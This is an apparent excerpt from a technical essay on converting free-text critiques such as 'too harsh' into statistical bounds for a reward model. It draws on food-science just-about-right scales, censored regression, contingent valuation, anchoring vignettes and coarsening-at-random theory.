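With just-about-right scales, people taste a product and rate one attribute at a time, for example from "much too weak" through "just about right" to "much too strong". According to *Just-About-Right (JAR) Scales* (2009), a manual from the standards organisation ASTM, these scales measure an attribute relative to the respondent's theoretical ideal. The answers resemble one-sided remarks, except that the researcher chooses the attribute and satisfied respondents answer "just about right" instead of saying nothing. Many studies also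 record how much people like the product overall, so they show how attribute bounds relate to something like reward.

Researchers usually connect the two with penalty analysis. Lawless defines a penalty as the drop in scores that comes with a level other than "just about right". As *Sensory Perception and Willingness to Pay for a Local Ancient Pear Variety* describes, researchers group respondents by their answer, compare each group's average liking with that of the "just about right" group, and usually ignore groups with less than 20 per cent of respondents. In *The meatball matchup*, people who found a beef meatball not savoury enough rated its taste 1.36 points lower than those who found it just right. For a soy and wheat meatball, the penalty was 0.71 points.

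The same procedure would work for critiques that come with ratings, but its results are easy to misread. In the essay example, the penalty is 10.6 points for "too harsh" and 7.7 for "too soft", even though the critic's reward curve is symmetric. The penalties differ because the assistant's "too harsh" outputs are further from the ideal, on average, than its "too soft" ones.

The same ambiguity appears in the ratings of 27 black coffees by 118 people that Gunning, Serantes Laforgue and colleagues (2026) analysed in *AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data*. Coffees with too much and too little acidity were almost equally unpopular, but people were more accepting of too little flavour intensity than of too much. They may dislike overly strong coffee more than weak coffee, or the strong coffees may have been further from their ideal than the weak ones. Average liking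 scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

The level people call "just right" is often not the one they like best. In *Goldilocks would approve*, Popper and Kroll describe an experiment by Epler, Chambers and Kemp with five lemonades. The best sugar concentration was about 9.5 per cent according to the just-about-right answers and about 10.5 per cent according to the liking scores. A separate group of tasters preferred the sweeter version. In a study of a fruit drink, the just-about-right optimum for the sweetener aspartame was 20 per cent below the liking optimum.

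*Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product to minimizing deviations* (2015) tested this with several attributes at once. Its 388 participants each tasted 4 of 20 coffee-flavoured milk drinks. The researchers used the responses to derive one recipe that minimised reports of "too much" and "too little", and another that maximised liking. The liking-based recipe had less coffee and more milk and sugar, and people significantly preferred it in a direct comparison. The paper concludes that consumers sincerely believe they want dark, rich coffee when they do not.

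Popper and Kroll suggest that an attribute's name can bias the answers. Bitterness sounds like a fault, so people tend to call coffee too bitter even if some bitterness adds to their enjoyment. "Harsh" also sounds like a fault, and if critics react to it in the same way, an assistant that avoids every "too harsh" remark will be softer than the one they would rate highest. Calling the attribute "severity" or "strictness" might reduce the bias, but critics who write freely choose their own words.

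Food research also gives reason to doubt that each remark concerns one value on one scale. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Pulling Consumer Perceptions From the JAR* warns that adding cocoa may not fix a product with too little chocolate flavour, but that adding fat or vanilla, or darkening the colour, may. It also describes people who rate most attributes well or badly according to how much they like the product overall. Their answers would look like bounds on an attribute but would actually bound reward.

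The limit for one attribute can also depend on another. Popper and Kroll note that more citrus flavour in a soft drink may change how much carbonation people want. Vickers and Lin had 46 people taste lemonade and found that overall liking was more closely related to a scale for the balance of sweet and sour than to separate scales for sweetness and sourness. Similarly, a critic's limit for harshness could rise with the amount of praise in the comments.

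Asking people for critiques may also change the ratings they give. In a study of four dairy desserts that Popper and Kroll describe, respondents who answered just-about-right questions gave different liking scores from those who rated only their liking. Thinking about an ideal may lead people to look for reasons for their rating, and those reasons may change it. A developer could check for this by having a second group rate the same outputs without writing critiques.

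### Harder remarks

Small changes in wording can change the interval. The table gives the truncated-normal mean for several remarks about the essay assistant, again with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 before truncation.

| Remark | Interval for harshness | Implied mean |
|---|---|---|
| "harsh" | above an uncertain threshold | depends on the threshold |
| "too harsh" | above 6 | 7.28 |
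| "a bit too harsh" | 6 to 7, if "a bit" covers one point | 6.47 |
| "too harsh for a beginner" | above 4, if that is the limit for beginners | 6.02 |
| "too harsh but accurate" | above 6 | 7.28 |
| "too harsh", about comments that are really too vague | none | 5.00 |

**"Harsh."** Without "too", the critic may not be objecting at all, since some writers want harsh comments. The threshold is also uncertain. Xiang and colleagues examine a model by Lassiter and Goodman in which a listener works out the threshold $\theta$ and the harshness *h* together:

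$$P(h, \theta \mid \text{"harsh"}) \propto P(\text{"harsh"} \mid h, \theta)\,P(h)\,P(\theta)$$

The first factor is the probability that a speaker would choose the word, which depends on how informative the word is. "Harsh" would convey very little if three quarters of outputs exceeded its threshold, and it would rarely apply if only 1 per cent did. The listener therefore settles on thresholds in between and concludes that the output is clearly harsher than average. Xiang and colleagues found that models of this kind of inference match what people take a sentence to communicate better than they match judgments of whether it is true. Because "harsh" compares an output with other outputs, its threshold may shift when the assistant changes.

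Some adjectives have a fixed threshold. "Bent" can apply to anything that is not perfectly straight, and "inaccurate" works similarly. A critic who calls an answer inaccurate therefore means that it has more than zero errors, and the analyst does not have to estimate the threshold. People still use these adjectives loosely in casual speech, as when they call a theatre with a few occupied seats empty.

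If the critic means it literally, "a bit too harsh" is more informative than "too harsh" because it adds an upper bound: the harshness exceeds the limit by only a little. But some critics write "a bit" out of politeness, and an analyst who takes them at their word will underestimate the harshness.

The remark "too harsh for a beginner" places an output's harshness above the limit for beginners, and it implies little about what an experienced writer could take. If the analyst used the general limit of 6 instead, an output with a harshness of 5 would be wrongly recorded as above 6. Dropping "too" makes the phrase ambiguous. In *Functional Standards and the Absolute / Relative Distinction*, Bylinina contrasts "tall for a 3-year-old", which compares a child with other children, with "expensive for a 3-year-old", said of a hat, which concerns what is sensible to buy for a child. "Harsh for a beginner"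 could likewise mean harsher than beginners usually get or harsher than they should get, and only the second meaning is an objection.

"Too harsh but accurate" puts the same bound on harshness as "too harsh", but the critic also praises another attribute, accuracy. Turning the whole critique into a low total reward would penalise the accuracy along with the tone.

A student may call comments "too harsh" when they are mild but too vague to act on. The correct interval for harshness is then the whole scale, so recording "above 6" adds a false observation. More remarks of this kind would not reveal the mistake. One test is to make the comments milder without changing anything else and see whether the complaint disappears.

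### Turning remarks into bounds with a language model

Simple text rules like those Chen and colleagues used would miss most of these distinctions. A language model, which LILO already uses to read comments, could handle more varied wording.

To extract bounds, the model would split a critique into separate remarks and record each remark's attribute, direction, any purpose or audience, and any wording that narrows the interval. For example, the critique "Accurate, but a bit too harsh for a beginner, and 200 words too long" places harshness slightly above the limit for beginners and length exactly 200 words above its limit. It also praises accuracy, but that praise gives no bound.

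The remark about length is unusual because it includes a distance. Bylinina observes that "too" combines easily with measurements, as in "2m too deep". A critique of an attribute that people can count may therefore contain more than a one-sided bound. Harshness has no natural unit, so critics can rarely be as precise about it.

The language model should record which limit the remark "too harsh" refers to and leave the limit's value for the statistical model to estimate. If it translated the remark directly into "above 6", the 6 would reflect the language model's own standard for acceptable harshness. It should also be able to record no bound, for complaints that don't fit any scale.

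Even so, the conversion adds errors. The model may miss a negation and read "not too harsh" as "too harsh". It may mistake a remark about the student's essay for one about the assistant's comments. It may treat "harsh", "rude" and "negative" as one attribute, although an output can be negative and polite.

Even a low error rate can make the records in the rarer category much less reliable. Suppose the model reverses the direction of 5 per cent of one-sided remarks and makes no other mistakes. Among 1,000 outputs in the essay example, critics call 309 "too harsh" and 67 "too soft". The reversals move 15 remarks from "too harsh" to "too soft" and 3 the other way. The analyst then has 79 records of "too soft", and about a fifth of them are wrong.

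The likelihood can allow for this if the analyst knows the error rate. The probability of a recorded "too soft" becomes

$$0.95\,P(y^* < 2) + 0.05\,P(y^* > 6)$$

If the network predicts a harshness of 9, a recorded "too soft" adds 8.4 to the loss under the original formula and 3.1 under the corrected one, which keeps a few reversed remarks from dominating training. People can estimate the error rate by labeling a sample of critiques by hand and comparing their labels with the model's.

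A single error rate is not enough if the language model's mistakes depend on the output. The model often needs the output to work out what a remark refers to, but its record may then reflect the output rather than the critique. For example, it may record an ambiguous critique as "too harsh" because the comments being critiqued are severe. Its errors would then vary with the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. The hand-labelled sample should therefore cover mild, moderate and severe outputs. Converting the critiques again with the outputs hidden would show how often seeing the output changes the record.

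## Where the critic's limit lies and whether it can be estimated

The examples so far have given the essay critic a limit of 6. Real critics never state such a number, so "too harsh" means only that one unknown amount, the output's harshness, exceeds another, the critic's limit. If all critics shared one fixed limit, an analyst would not need to know it, because it would only shift the reward scale. But limits differ between people and tasks, and may change over time.

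### A limit with its own equation

*Censored Regression Models with Unobserved Stochastic Censoring Thresholds* (Nelson, 1974) starts with a problem from labour economics. A married woman takes a job only if the wage offered exceeds the value of her time at home. Researchers see the wage only if she works, and they never see the value of her time, which acts as the limit. Tobin's model requires a known limit, so Nelson modelled the limit with its own regression equation. Nelson published the method in a 1977 journal article of the same title.

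For critiques, let *h* be the harshness of an output and *t* the limit of the critic who reads it:

$$h = x'\beta + u, \qquad t = x'\gamma + v$$

The covariates *x* describe the essay, the output and the critic. Their effects on harshness are $\beta$, and their effects on the limit are $\gamma$. The errors *u* and *v* follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_t$ and covariance $\sigma_{ht}$. The critic says "too harsh" when *h* exceeds *t*, which has probability

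$$P(\text{"too harsh"} \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x'\beta - x'\gamma}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_t^2 - 2\sigma_{ht}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap between harshness and limit.

### What the remarks alone can identify

As with a single known limit, the remarks can't fix the unit of harshness, because multiplying $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ by the same number leaves the probability unchanged. The analyst can learn that one covariate matters twice as much as another, but not how many points either of them adds. When the limit is unknown, the position on the scale is open too, because raising every output and every limit by the same amount also changes nothing. These three cases produce identical data:

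| Mean harshness | Limit | Spread | Share of "too harsh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 31% |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 31% |

In each case the limit lies half a standard deviation above the mean, and that ratio is all the remarks reveal.

Covariates that affect both harshness and the limit cause more trouble, because the remarks identify only the difference between the two effects, again up to scale. For example, critics might say "too harsh" about 31 per cent of comments on experienced writers' essays and 50 per cent of comments on beginners' essays. The assistant may be harsher with beginners, with a mean harshness of 6 instead of 5 and the same limit of 6. Or it may be milder with beginners, with a mean of 4, while critics apply a lower limit of 4. The developer should soften the comments on beginners' essays in both cases, but if the second explanation is true, a reward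 model that learned the first would wrongly score those comments as harsher than the others.

The spread is ambiguous too. A $\sigma$ of 2 could come entirely from differences between outputs, or from outputs with a standard deviation of 1.6 and limits with a standard deviation of 1.2, if the two are unrelated. Outputs called "too harsh" have an average harshness of 7.28 in the first case, as before, but only 6.46 in the second, because some complaints come from critics with unusually low limits.

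Two known limits would be enough to determine the mean and standard deviation, as the limits of 2 and 6 were earlier. If 31 per cent of outputs exceed a limit of 6 and 69 per cent of similar outputs exceed a limit of 4, then 6 is half a standard deviation above the mean and 4 is half a standard deviation below it. The mean is therefore 5 and the standard deviation is 2.

### When the analyst can measure the attribute

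The problem becomes much easier if the analyst can measure the attribute directly, as with length. If critics call 31 per cent of 300-word answers "too long" and 69 per cent of 400-word answers, their limits have a mean of 350 words and a standard deviation of 100. The calculation is the same as before, except that the analyst now knows the value of each output and estimates the distribution of the limits.

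This calculation assumes that length is unrelated to the critic's limit. The assumption fails if the assistant writes longer answers for people who like them, because the critics who see 400 words will then be more tolerant. Nelson showed that when the covariance is also unknown, even exact values for every case are not enough without at least one further restriction. One option is to assume that the covariance is zero, and another is to find a covariate that affects the value but not the limit. A developer could create such a covariate by giving the assistant a hidden instruction to add 50 words to a random half of its answers, which would change their length but not what the critic tolerates.

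Nelson's data lay between these cases, with exact wages for the women who worked and, for the others, only which side of the limit the wage fell on. Identification depended entirely on the exact wages, and Nelson called it marginal even when the formal conditions hold. In a small simulation that supports this description, Nelson drew ten samples of 100 cases from a model with known coefficients and estimated both equations together.

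| Quantity | True value | Average estimate | Range over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one covariate on the value | −1 | −1.00 | −1.26 to −0.71 |
| Effect of one covariate on the limit | −1 | −0.99 | −1.33 to −0.79 |
| Spread of the values | 1 | 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.34 |
| Spread of the limits | 1 | 0.78 | 0.29 to 1.32 |
| Covariance of the errors | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.32 to 0.80 |

The estimated effects on the limit were fairly accurate, but the estimated spread of the limits was off by as much as a factor of three. Ten samples are too few to measure the bias precisely, but estimates from critiques are likely to be worse, because remarks about harshness lack the exact values that these samples contained.

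The model was also hard to fit. The log likelihood is not concave over much of the range of possible coefficients, so the usual Newton search can fail from a poor starting point. The search often moved in the right direction but took steps so large that the variances left their permitted range, so Nelson switched to an algorithm that controls step length. To find starting values, Nelson ran least squares on the exact observations, predicted the missing values, and then fitted a probit for the limit, assuming zero covariance.

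Nelson's application of the model shows how hard it can be to find the required restriction. Using a sample of 750 married women from the 1960 US census, Nelson estimated the average value of their time at home at 2.61 dollars an hour. An older method, which replaced missing wages with the average for similar women, gave 2.27 dollars. Work experience would have been a good covariate for the wage alone, but the census did not record it, so Nelson used age instead. Because age also affects the value of time, Nelson had to assume zero covariance, but called that assumption doubtful.

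### Setting the limits at random

Economists who study public goods avoid much of this problem by choosing the limits themselves. They use contingent valuation surveys to estimate what people would pay for something with no market price, such as a protected wetland. In the single-bounded version, researchers ask each respondent whether she would pay one amount, called the bid, which they vary at random between respondents. A "yes" means her willingness to pay is at least the bid, and a "no" means it is lower.

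If willingness to pay has mean $x'\beta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a "yes" to a bid *b* is

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x, b) = \Phi\left(\frac{x'\beta - b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Because the bid *b* is in dollars and varies, its estimated coefficient is $-1/\sigma$, which fixes the scale. Dividing the other coefficients by $1/\sigma$ converts them to dollars. Trudy Ann Cameron's 1988 paper *A new paradigm for valuing non-market goods using referendum data* made this point with a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Other economists had been analysing such answers like ordinary choices, and Cameron argued that this discarded the extra information in the known bids.

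The same design could measure tolerance limits. A developer would give critics answers of randomly chosen length and ask whether each one is too long. The critic's limit corresponds to willingness to pay, and the answer's length to the bid. Random assignment makes the length independent of the critic's limit, so the developer does not have to assume zero covariance. To measure a limit on harshness, the developer would first need outputs whose harshness is known on some scale.

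One yes-or-no answer per person provides little information, and the results depend on who happens to get which bid. In *Referendum contingent valuation estimates*, Cameron and Huppert took answers from one payment-card survey and simulated 200 samples of the yes-or-no answers the same people would have given to random bids. The estimates varied surprisingly widely, even though the people's preferences were the same in every sample.

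A second question narrows the interval. In the double-bounded design, a "yes" to the first bid leads to a higher bid and a "no" to a lower one. *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen, 1991) proved that this makes large-sample estimates more precise than the single-bounded design does, and found a substantial gain in a survey about wetlands in California's San Joaquin Valley. Some respondents first heard a bid of 50 dollars, followed by 110 after a "yes" or 25 after a "no". Their answers placed the most each would pay below 25 dollars, between 25 and 50, between 50 and 110, or above 110.

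An and Ayala (1996), in *Nonparametric Estimation of a Survivor Function with Across-Interval-Censored Data*, reanalysed 569 of these interviews without assuming a normal curve. The survey had used five sets of bids, from (25, 40, 80) to (55, 110, 170), so the intervals overlapped. They estimated that 90 per cent of people would pay more than 25 dollars, 53 per cent more than 110, and 46 per cent more than 125. The median therefore lies between 110 and 125 dollars. But 38 per cent would pay more than 170 dollars, the highest bid, and the average can't be estimated without assuming how much more. Similarly, if a developer's longest test answer had 600 words and some critics tolerated every answer, the developer would have to assume how much longer an answer those critics would accept to estimate the average limit.

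The raw answers are also inconsistent. Of the people whose first bid was 50 dollars, 42 per cent went on to accept 110, while 49 per cent of those whose first bid was 65 dollars went on to accept 125. Anyone willing to pay 125 dollars should also be willing to pay 110, so the estimator pooled the two shares into one of 46 per cent. With about 130 people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference.

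Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which the first bid influences later answers, perhaps because respondents take it as a hint about what the good is worth. Suppose a respondent whose true value is 82 dollars accepts a first bid of 40, but the low bid moves her value a quarter of the way towards it, to 71.50. She then rejects a second bid of 80, and the researcher records an interval of 40 to 80, which does not contain her original value. The interval likelihood treats the recorded interval as correct, so asking more people would not remove the error.

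*One-and-One-Half-Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello, 2002) cites evidence that some second answers are inconsistent with the first, and proposes a format that reduces the scope for this bias while keeping much of the precision gained from the second question. Household surveys face the same risk when they use unfolding brackets for people who cannot give an exact figure for something like their savings. The interviewer asks whether the amount is above one figure, then asks about a higher or lower one, and the first figure can act as an anchor. The first output a critic judges might similarly set their idea of a normal length or tone. A developer can check for this by choosing the first output at random and comparing the estimated limits.

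### Random thresholds as a privacy method

*Interval Privacy* (Ding and Ding, 2021) proposes nearly the same design for protecting privacy. In its example, a company wants to know the distribution of salaries without learning anyone's salary. The system draws a random threshold for each person, independently of the salary, and asks only whether the salary is above it. If the thresholds cover the whole range of salaries, the answers identify the distribution without any assumption about its shape. A fixed threshold would not identify it, just as fixed limits do not with Turnbull's estimator.

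If the thresholds *U* are uniform between *a* and *b*, count each answer "at or below *U*" as $2U - b$ and each answer "above *U*" as $2U - a$. The average of these numbers is an unbiased estimate of the mean. For example, on the harshness scale of 0 to 10, an output at 7 lies above 70 per cent of the thresholds. The average of $2U$ is 10, and subtracting 10 in the other 30 per cent of cases lowers it by 3, to 7.

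But the individual numbers are very noisy. For the output at 7, their standard deviation is 3.5 points, so reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 50 answers. In a simulation with 1,000 normally distributed values and a standard deviation of 1, Ding and Ding found that the average of the exact values missed the true mean by 0.03. A Turnbull-type estimator, using only the answers, missed it by 0.12, and the simple formula by 0.29. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, matching the exact data with the better estimator would take roughly 16 times as many answers. The test was hard because thresholds ranged from −20 to 20, which made most answers predictable. Ding and Ding also derived the best distribution of thresholds for estimating a mean, which concentrates them where people are about equally likely to answer either way.

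Follow-up questions also help here. In an online survey with about 300 people in each of two groups, one group answered up to three random-threshold questions per topic and the other gave exact figures. Using the later answers as well as the first roughly halved the error in the estimated salary distribution, from 1.38 to 0.71 on the paper's measure. Participants could stop answering when they liked, and letting respondents choose their own intervals can introduce a separate bias.

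To use this method for harshness, a developer could show critics an output and a randomly chosen sample comment, then ask which is harsher. The sample's harshness would be the known threshold. This measures the output's harshness but not the critic's limit, and it replaces the free-text critique with a question. The design is more useful for calibrating a small sample than for interpreting a large existing collection of critiques, because a developer can't randomise the limits behind critiques that have already been written.

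### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have another way to measure how standards differ between people. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in the Indian state of Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor, report the least. People in the two states evidently apply different standards when they call themselves ill, so comparing their answers directly would wrongly make Bihar look healthier.

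The remedy is to have everyone judge the same cases. In a survey on political influence, respondents first rate how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then rate several fictional people on the same scale. One of them, Moses, lacks clean water, cannot vote and believes that nobody in government cares. Moses's situation is the same for every respondent, so differences in how they rate him show differences in how they use the scale. Researchers can correct the self-ratings by ranking each respondent among the fictional people or by fitting a statistical model that estimates the cut points between the answers.

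For critiques, the vignettes would be sample comments. Suppose the developer has five of them, with harshness 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and asks each critic which are too harsh. Anna objects to the last three, so her limit is between 3 and 5. Ben objects only to the last one, so his is between 7 and 9. If each limit is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval, and the harshness of outputs again has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the outputs Anna calls too harsh have an average harshness of 6.0, and the ones Ben calls too harsh have an average of 8.6.

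The method works with existing critiques if the developer can still reach the critics and their limits have not changed. It rests on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people judge the vignettes by the same standard as the real case. A student might tolerate severe comments on a stranger's essay but not on her own, and the vignettes would then overstate her limit. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives each vignette in the same way, apart from random error. This would fail if some critics read a blunt sample comment as hostile and others as efficient.

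Tests on health surveys have found problems with both assumptions. *Slipping Anchor*, by Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, examined older people's reports of their mental and physical functioning in England. If everyone perceives two vignettes the same way, the perceived difference between them should not vary systematically with people's characteristics, but it did. The paper also used objective measures of functioning to test response consistency and rejected it, although a weaker test did not reject it for mental functioning. Peracchi and Rossetti (2013) tested both assumptions together on European reports of pain. Their test was less likely to reject the assumptions when it used only one of the three vignettes or examined subgroups separately, so adding vignettes does not automatically make the correction safer.

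Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues devised a more direct test in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. They asked people to describe and rate their own health, then in a later interview showed them vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. A developer could do the same by recording a student's reaction to comments on her own essay and later showing her the same comments, lightly disguised, as comments on someone else's. If she objected to them the first time but found them acceptable the second, her limit for the samples would differ from her limit for her own work.

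### Limits that move as the model improves

Even a correct estimate of a limit may not stay correct. In the simplest experiment in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, that share then fell in steps to 6 per cent, and these students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group, for whom the share stayed at 50 per cent, did not change its standard.

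The shift still occurred when the researchers told people that blue dots would become less common, and when their share fell abruptly instead of gradually. In another experiment, the researchers asked some participants to answer consistently and offered others a 10-dollar bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The shift was smaller with the bonus but did not disappear. When blue dots became more common, the shift reversed, and people called fewer borderline dots blue.

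In one experiment with material closer to a critique, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One borderline proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching but is described as a remedy for it. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

Critics of an improving AI system are in a similar position. As training removes the essay assistant's harshest comments, critics may start to object to milder ones. Suppose training lowers the average harshness from 5 to 4. If the critic's limit stays at 6, the share of comments called "too harsh" falls from 31 to 16 per cent. If the limit also drops by one point, to 5, the share stays at 31 per cent. An analyst who assumes a fixed limit will then conclude that training has had no effect and will keep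 softening the comments. If the limit kept falling with the average, the assistant could become milder than the critic's ideal point of 4 without any drop in the share of complaints.

The model's version is another covariate that affects both harshness and the limit. It changes what critics see and may also change their standards, so we can identify only the difference between the two effects from their remarks. Pooling critiques of old and new versions makes the error worse, because the same words then refer to different limits.

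The direction of the shift depends on whether people get feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with 51 people in the main analysis and reduced the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback, people again called more borderline dots blue. When they were told after each dot whether their answer was right, they called fewer dots blue. People without feedback probably notice only that they are saying "blue" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. Ordinary users who comment on an AI system's tone get no such feedback, which suggests that their limits would fall. Paid annotators whose employer checks their answers against a key might move in the opposite direction.

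Whether a critic's standard shifts also depends on the subject matter. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe studies in which the standard shifted for judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also report Levari's finding that the shift shrinks or vanishes if the rare category includes more extreme cases as it becomes rarer. One explanation is that people judge each item partly by its position between the lowest and highest values they have seen. A developer might therefore keep critics' limits steadier by mixing a few very harsh comments into each round, though nobody in these studies was judging AI outputs.

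Replacing human critics with a model might not solve the problem. Albrecht and Spektor trained a neural network with a single hidden unit on sequences in which one category became rare, and the network favoured the common category instead. A network that small is weak evidence about large language models, but the result is a reason to test model critics for drift too.

A developer can detect a moving limit by showing critics the same reference set of old comments in every round, without telling them which comments are references. If critics call 31 per cent of the references "too harsh" in the first round and 50 per cent in a later one, the comments cannot be the cause, because they have not changed. If harshness in the reference set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the limit must have fallen from 6 to 5. At 400 independent judgments per round, each share has a standard error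 of about 2.5 percentage points, so a shift of this size would be easy to see. The references take up critics' time with outputs that the assistant no longer produces. They must also make up a small part of each round, because a large share of old, harsh comments would change what critics regard as normal.

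## When the bound depends on the value it bounds

Even with estimates of critics' limits, the interval likelihood is justified only if the fourth premise, independent censoring, also holds. This premise means that the placement of a bound gives no information about the latent value beyond the fact that the value lies within it. Researchers can arrange this when they set the bounds themselves, but it is much harder to defend when critics set them through their choice of words.

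### When an analyst can ignore the censoring process

The Monty Hall puzzle shows how a correct bound can mislead. A game show hides a prize behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door B to reveal a goat. The prize must now be behind A or C, and the probability that it is behind C is two thirds, because the host had to open B if the prize was behind C but would have opened it only half the time if the prize was behind A. Someone who considered only that the prize is behind A or C would think the two doors equally likely. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) uses the puzzle to distinguish the event that a value lies in a certain set from the event that someone observes that set. The interval likelihood contains only the probability of the first event.

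In *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, Heitjan and Rubin (1991) worked out when the difference does not matter. They treat rounded, censored and missing values as coarse data, in which each observation gives a set of possible values. Data are coarsened at random if every value in an observed set would have led to that observation with the same probability. The Monty Hall host violates this condition, because the probability that he opens the door he did is one half if the car is behind the contestant's door and one if it is behind the other closed door.

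For the essay assistant, let *f* be the density of harshness and *F* its cumulative distribution. Let *g(l, u | h)* be the probability that a critique yields the bounds *l* and *u* when the output's harshness is *h*. The full likelihood of one record is

$$\int_l^u g(l,u \mid h)\, f(h)\, dh = g(l,u)\,\big[F(u) - F(l)\big]$$

The equality holds only under coarsening at random, which makes *g* the same for every *h* between the bounds and so lets it move outside the integral. The logarithm then splits into two terms:

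$$\log g(l,u) + \log\big[F(u) - F(l)\big]$$

The first term describes how the bounds arise, and the second is the interval likelihood. An analyst estimating *F* can drop the first term if it shares no parameters with *F*, which is Heitjan and Rubin's second condition. Experiments by Levari and colleagues suggest that critics' limits may follow the average harshness of the assistant's outputs. The limits would then contain evidence about that average, which dropping the first term would discard.

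Independent censoring implies coarsening at random. *Likelihood inferences with interval–censored data* (Oller, Gómez and Calle, 2003) proves that coarsening at random is equivalent to the condition that observing an interval gives no information beyond the fact that the value lies in it. This condition is close to the fourth premise.

### Limits that differ between critics

Limits can vary from critic to critic without violating the premise. Suppose half the critics have a limit of 4 and half have a limit of 6, the analyst knows each critic's limit, and the platform assigns outputs without regard to the critic. Each critic's division of the scale is then fixed before the output arrives. Jaeger calls such data coarsened completely at random and argues that this is the most reasonable assumption about how coarse data arise. As in the earlier example with these limits, the interval likelihood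 then recovers the outputs' mean of 5 and standard deviation of 2.

Now suppose the assistant adapts to its critics. It gives the strict critics outputs with an average harshness of 4 and the tolerant critics outputs with an average of 6. The standard deviation within each group is 1.73, so the overall mean and standard deviation are still 5 and 2. Each group now objects to half of the outputs it sees. Across both groups, 38 per cent of outputs lie between 4 and 6. An analyst who overlooks the adaptation will infer that 50 per cent of outputs exceed 4 and 50 per cent exceed 6, which implies that none lie in between.

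Including the critic's group as a covariate removes this error, because everyone in a group has the same limit. The analyst then correctly estimates averages of 4 and 6, although one limit per group is not enough to determine the spread. Whether censoring is independent therefore depends on what the analyst has recorded.

### Critics choose how precise to be

Critics also decide how much detail to give, and this can violate the premise even if they all share a known limit. Suppose the limit is 6, and critics call half of the outputs between 6 and 7 "a bit too harsh" and the other half, along with everything above 7, "too harsh". Every remark is true and every bound is correct, but the probability of "too harsh" still depends on how far above 6 the output is, just as the host's choice of door depends on where the prize is.

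The outputs that critics call "too harsh" average 7.54 in harshness, whereas the interval likelihood implies 7.28. The error is much larger with Turnbull's estimator, which does not assume a normal distribution. Because the range from 6 to 7 lies inside both intervals, the estimator would imply that no output exceeds 7, when 16 per cent do.

The problem arises whatever the exact percentages are. Jaeger proves that data cannot be coarsened at random if one value allows every observation that another value allows, and more besides. An output at 8 can only be called "too harsh", while one at 6.5 can be called "too harsh" or "a bit too harsh". The premise would hold if critics also called half of the outputs above 7 "far too harsh", because the plain "too harsh" would then have a probability of one half for every output above the limit.

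Oller and colleagues give a weaker condition that is still sufficient for the interval likelihood, the constant-sum condition. Each interval has a ratio, which is the share of records with that interval divided by the probability that a value falls in it. For every possible value, the ratios of the intervals that contain it must add up to 1. In the example, they add up to 1.26 for values between 6 and 7 and to 0.76 for values above 7. With "far too harsh" added to the critics' vocabulary, both sums are 1. Oller, Gómez and Calle (2007), in *Interval censoring*, show that the distribution of the latent value is not identified if this condition fails.

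An analyst cannot compute these sums without knowing the true probabilities, and the data often cannot show whether the condition holds. Oller and colleagues show that the constant-sum condition is untestable when the values and bounds come from the same finite list, such as whole points on the harshness scale. *On the testability of the CAR assumption* notes that coarsening at random is also untestable in data that contain only exact values and lower bounds. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for Categorical Data*, finds that assuming a particular family of distributions can make it testable. But a failed test could then mean that the family is wrong. According to *An Algorithmic and a geometric characterization of coarsening at random* (2008), anyone who does not believe the assumption has to model the coarsening process itself. Survey researchers have found another option, which is to collect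 a second answer.

### Self-selected intervals

Some surveys let people answer with an interval of their choice. Someone who does not know the exact price of rice might say "30 to 50 pesos". *Approach to Analysis of Self-Selected Interval Data* (Belyaev and Kriström, 2010) proposes an estimator for such answers that extends Turnbull's. As with a critique, the respondent chooses the bounds, and the choice may depend on the true value. For example, if people tend to name intervals that reach far below their best guess and only slightly above it, most of the true values would lie in the upper halves of the intervals.

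A second question can reveal such habits. *Two-step approach to Self-Selected Interval Data in Elicitation Surveys* (Belyaev and Kriström, 2012) uses the intervals from a first step to build the brackets for a second. *Maximum likelihood estimation for survey data with informative interval censoring* (Angelov and Ekström, 2019) develops a related design. A pilot survey provides a list of endpoints that people commonly use. In the main survey, each respondent states an interval, the researchers split it at one or two randomly chosen points from the list, and the respondent picks the part that contains the value. In another version, the researchers split the interval near its middle and then split the chosen half again.

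To see why this restores identification, let $w_k$ be the share of respondents who state interval *k*, and let $p_{j \mid k}$ be the share of those respondents whose value lies in a small part *j* of it. The probability that a value lies in part *j* is then

$$P(j) = \sum_k w_k\, p_{j \mid k}$$

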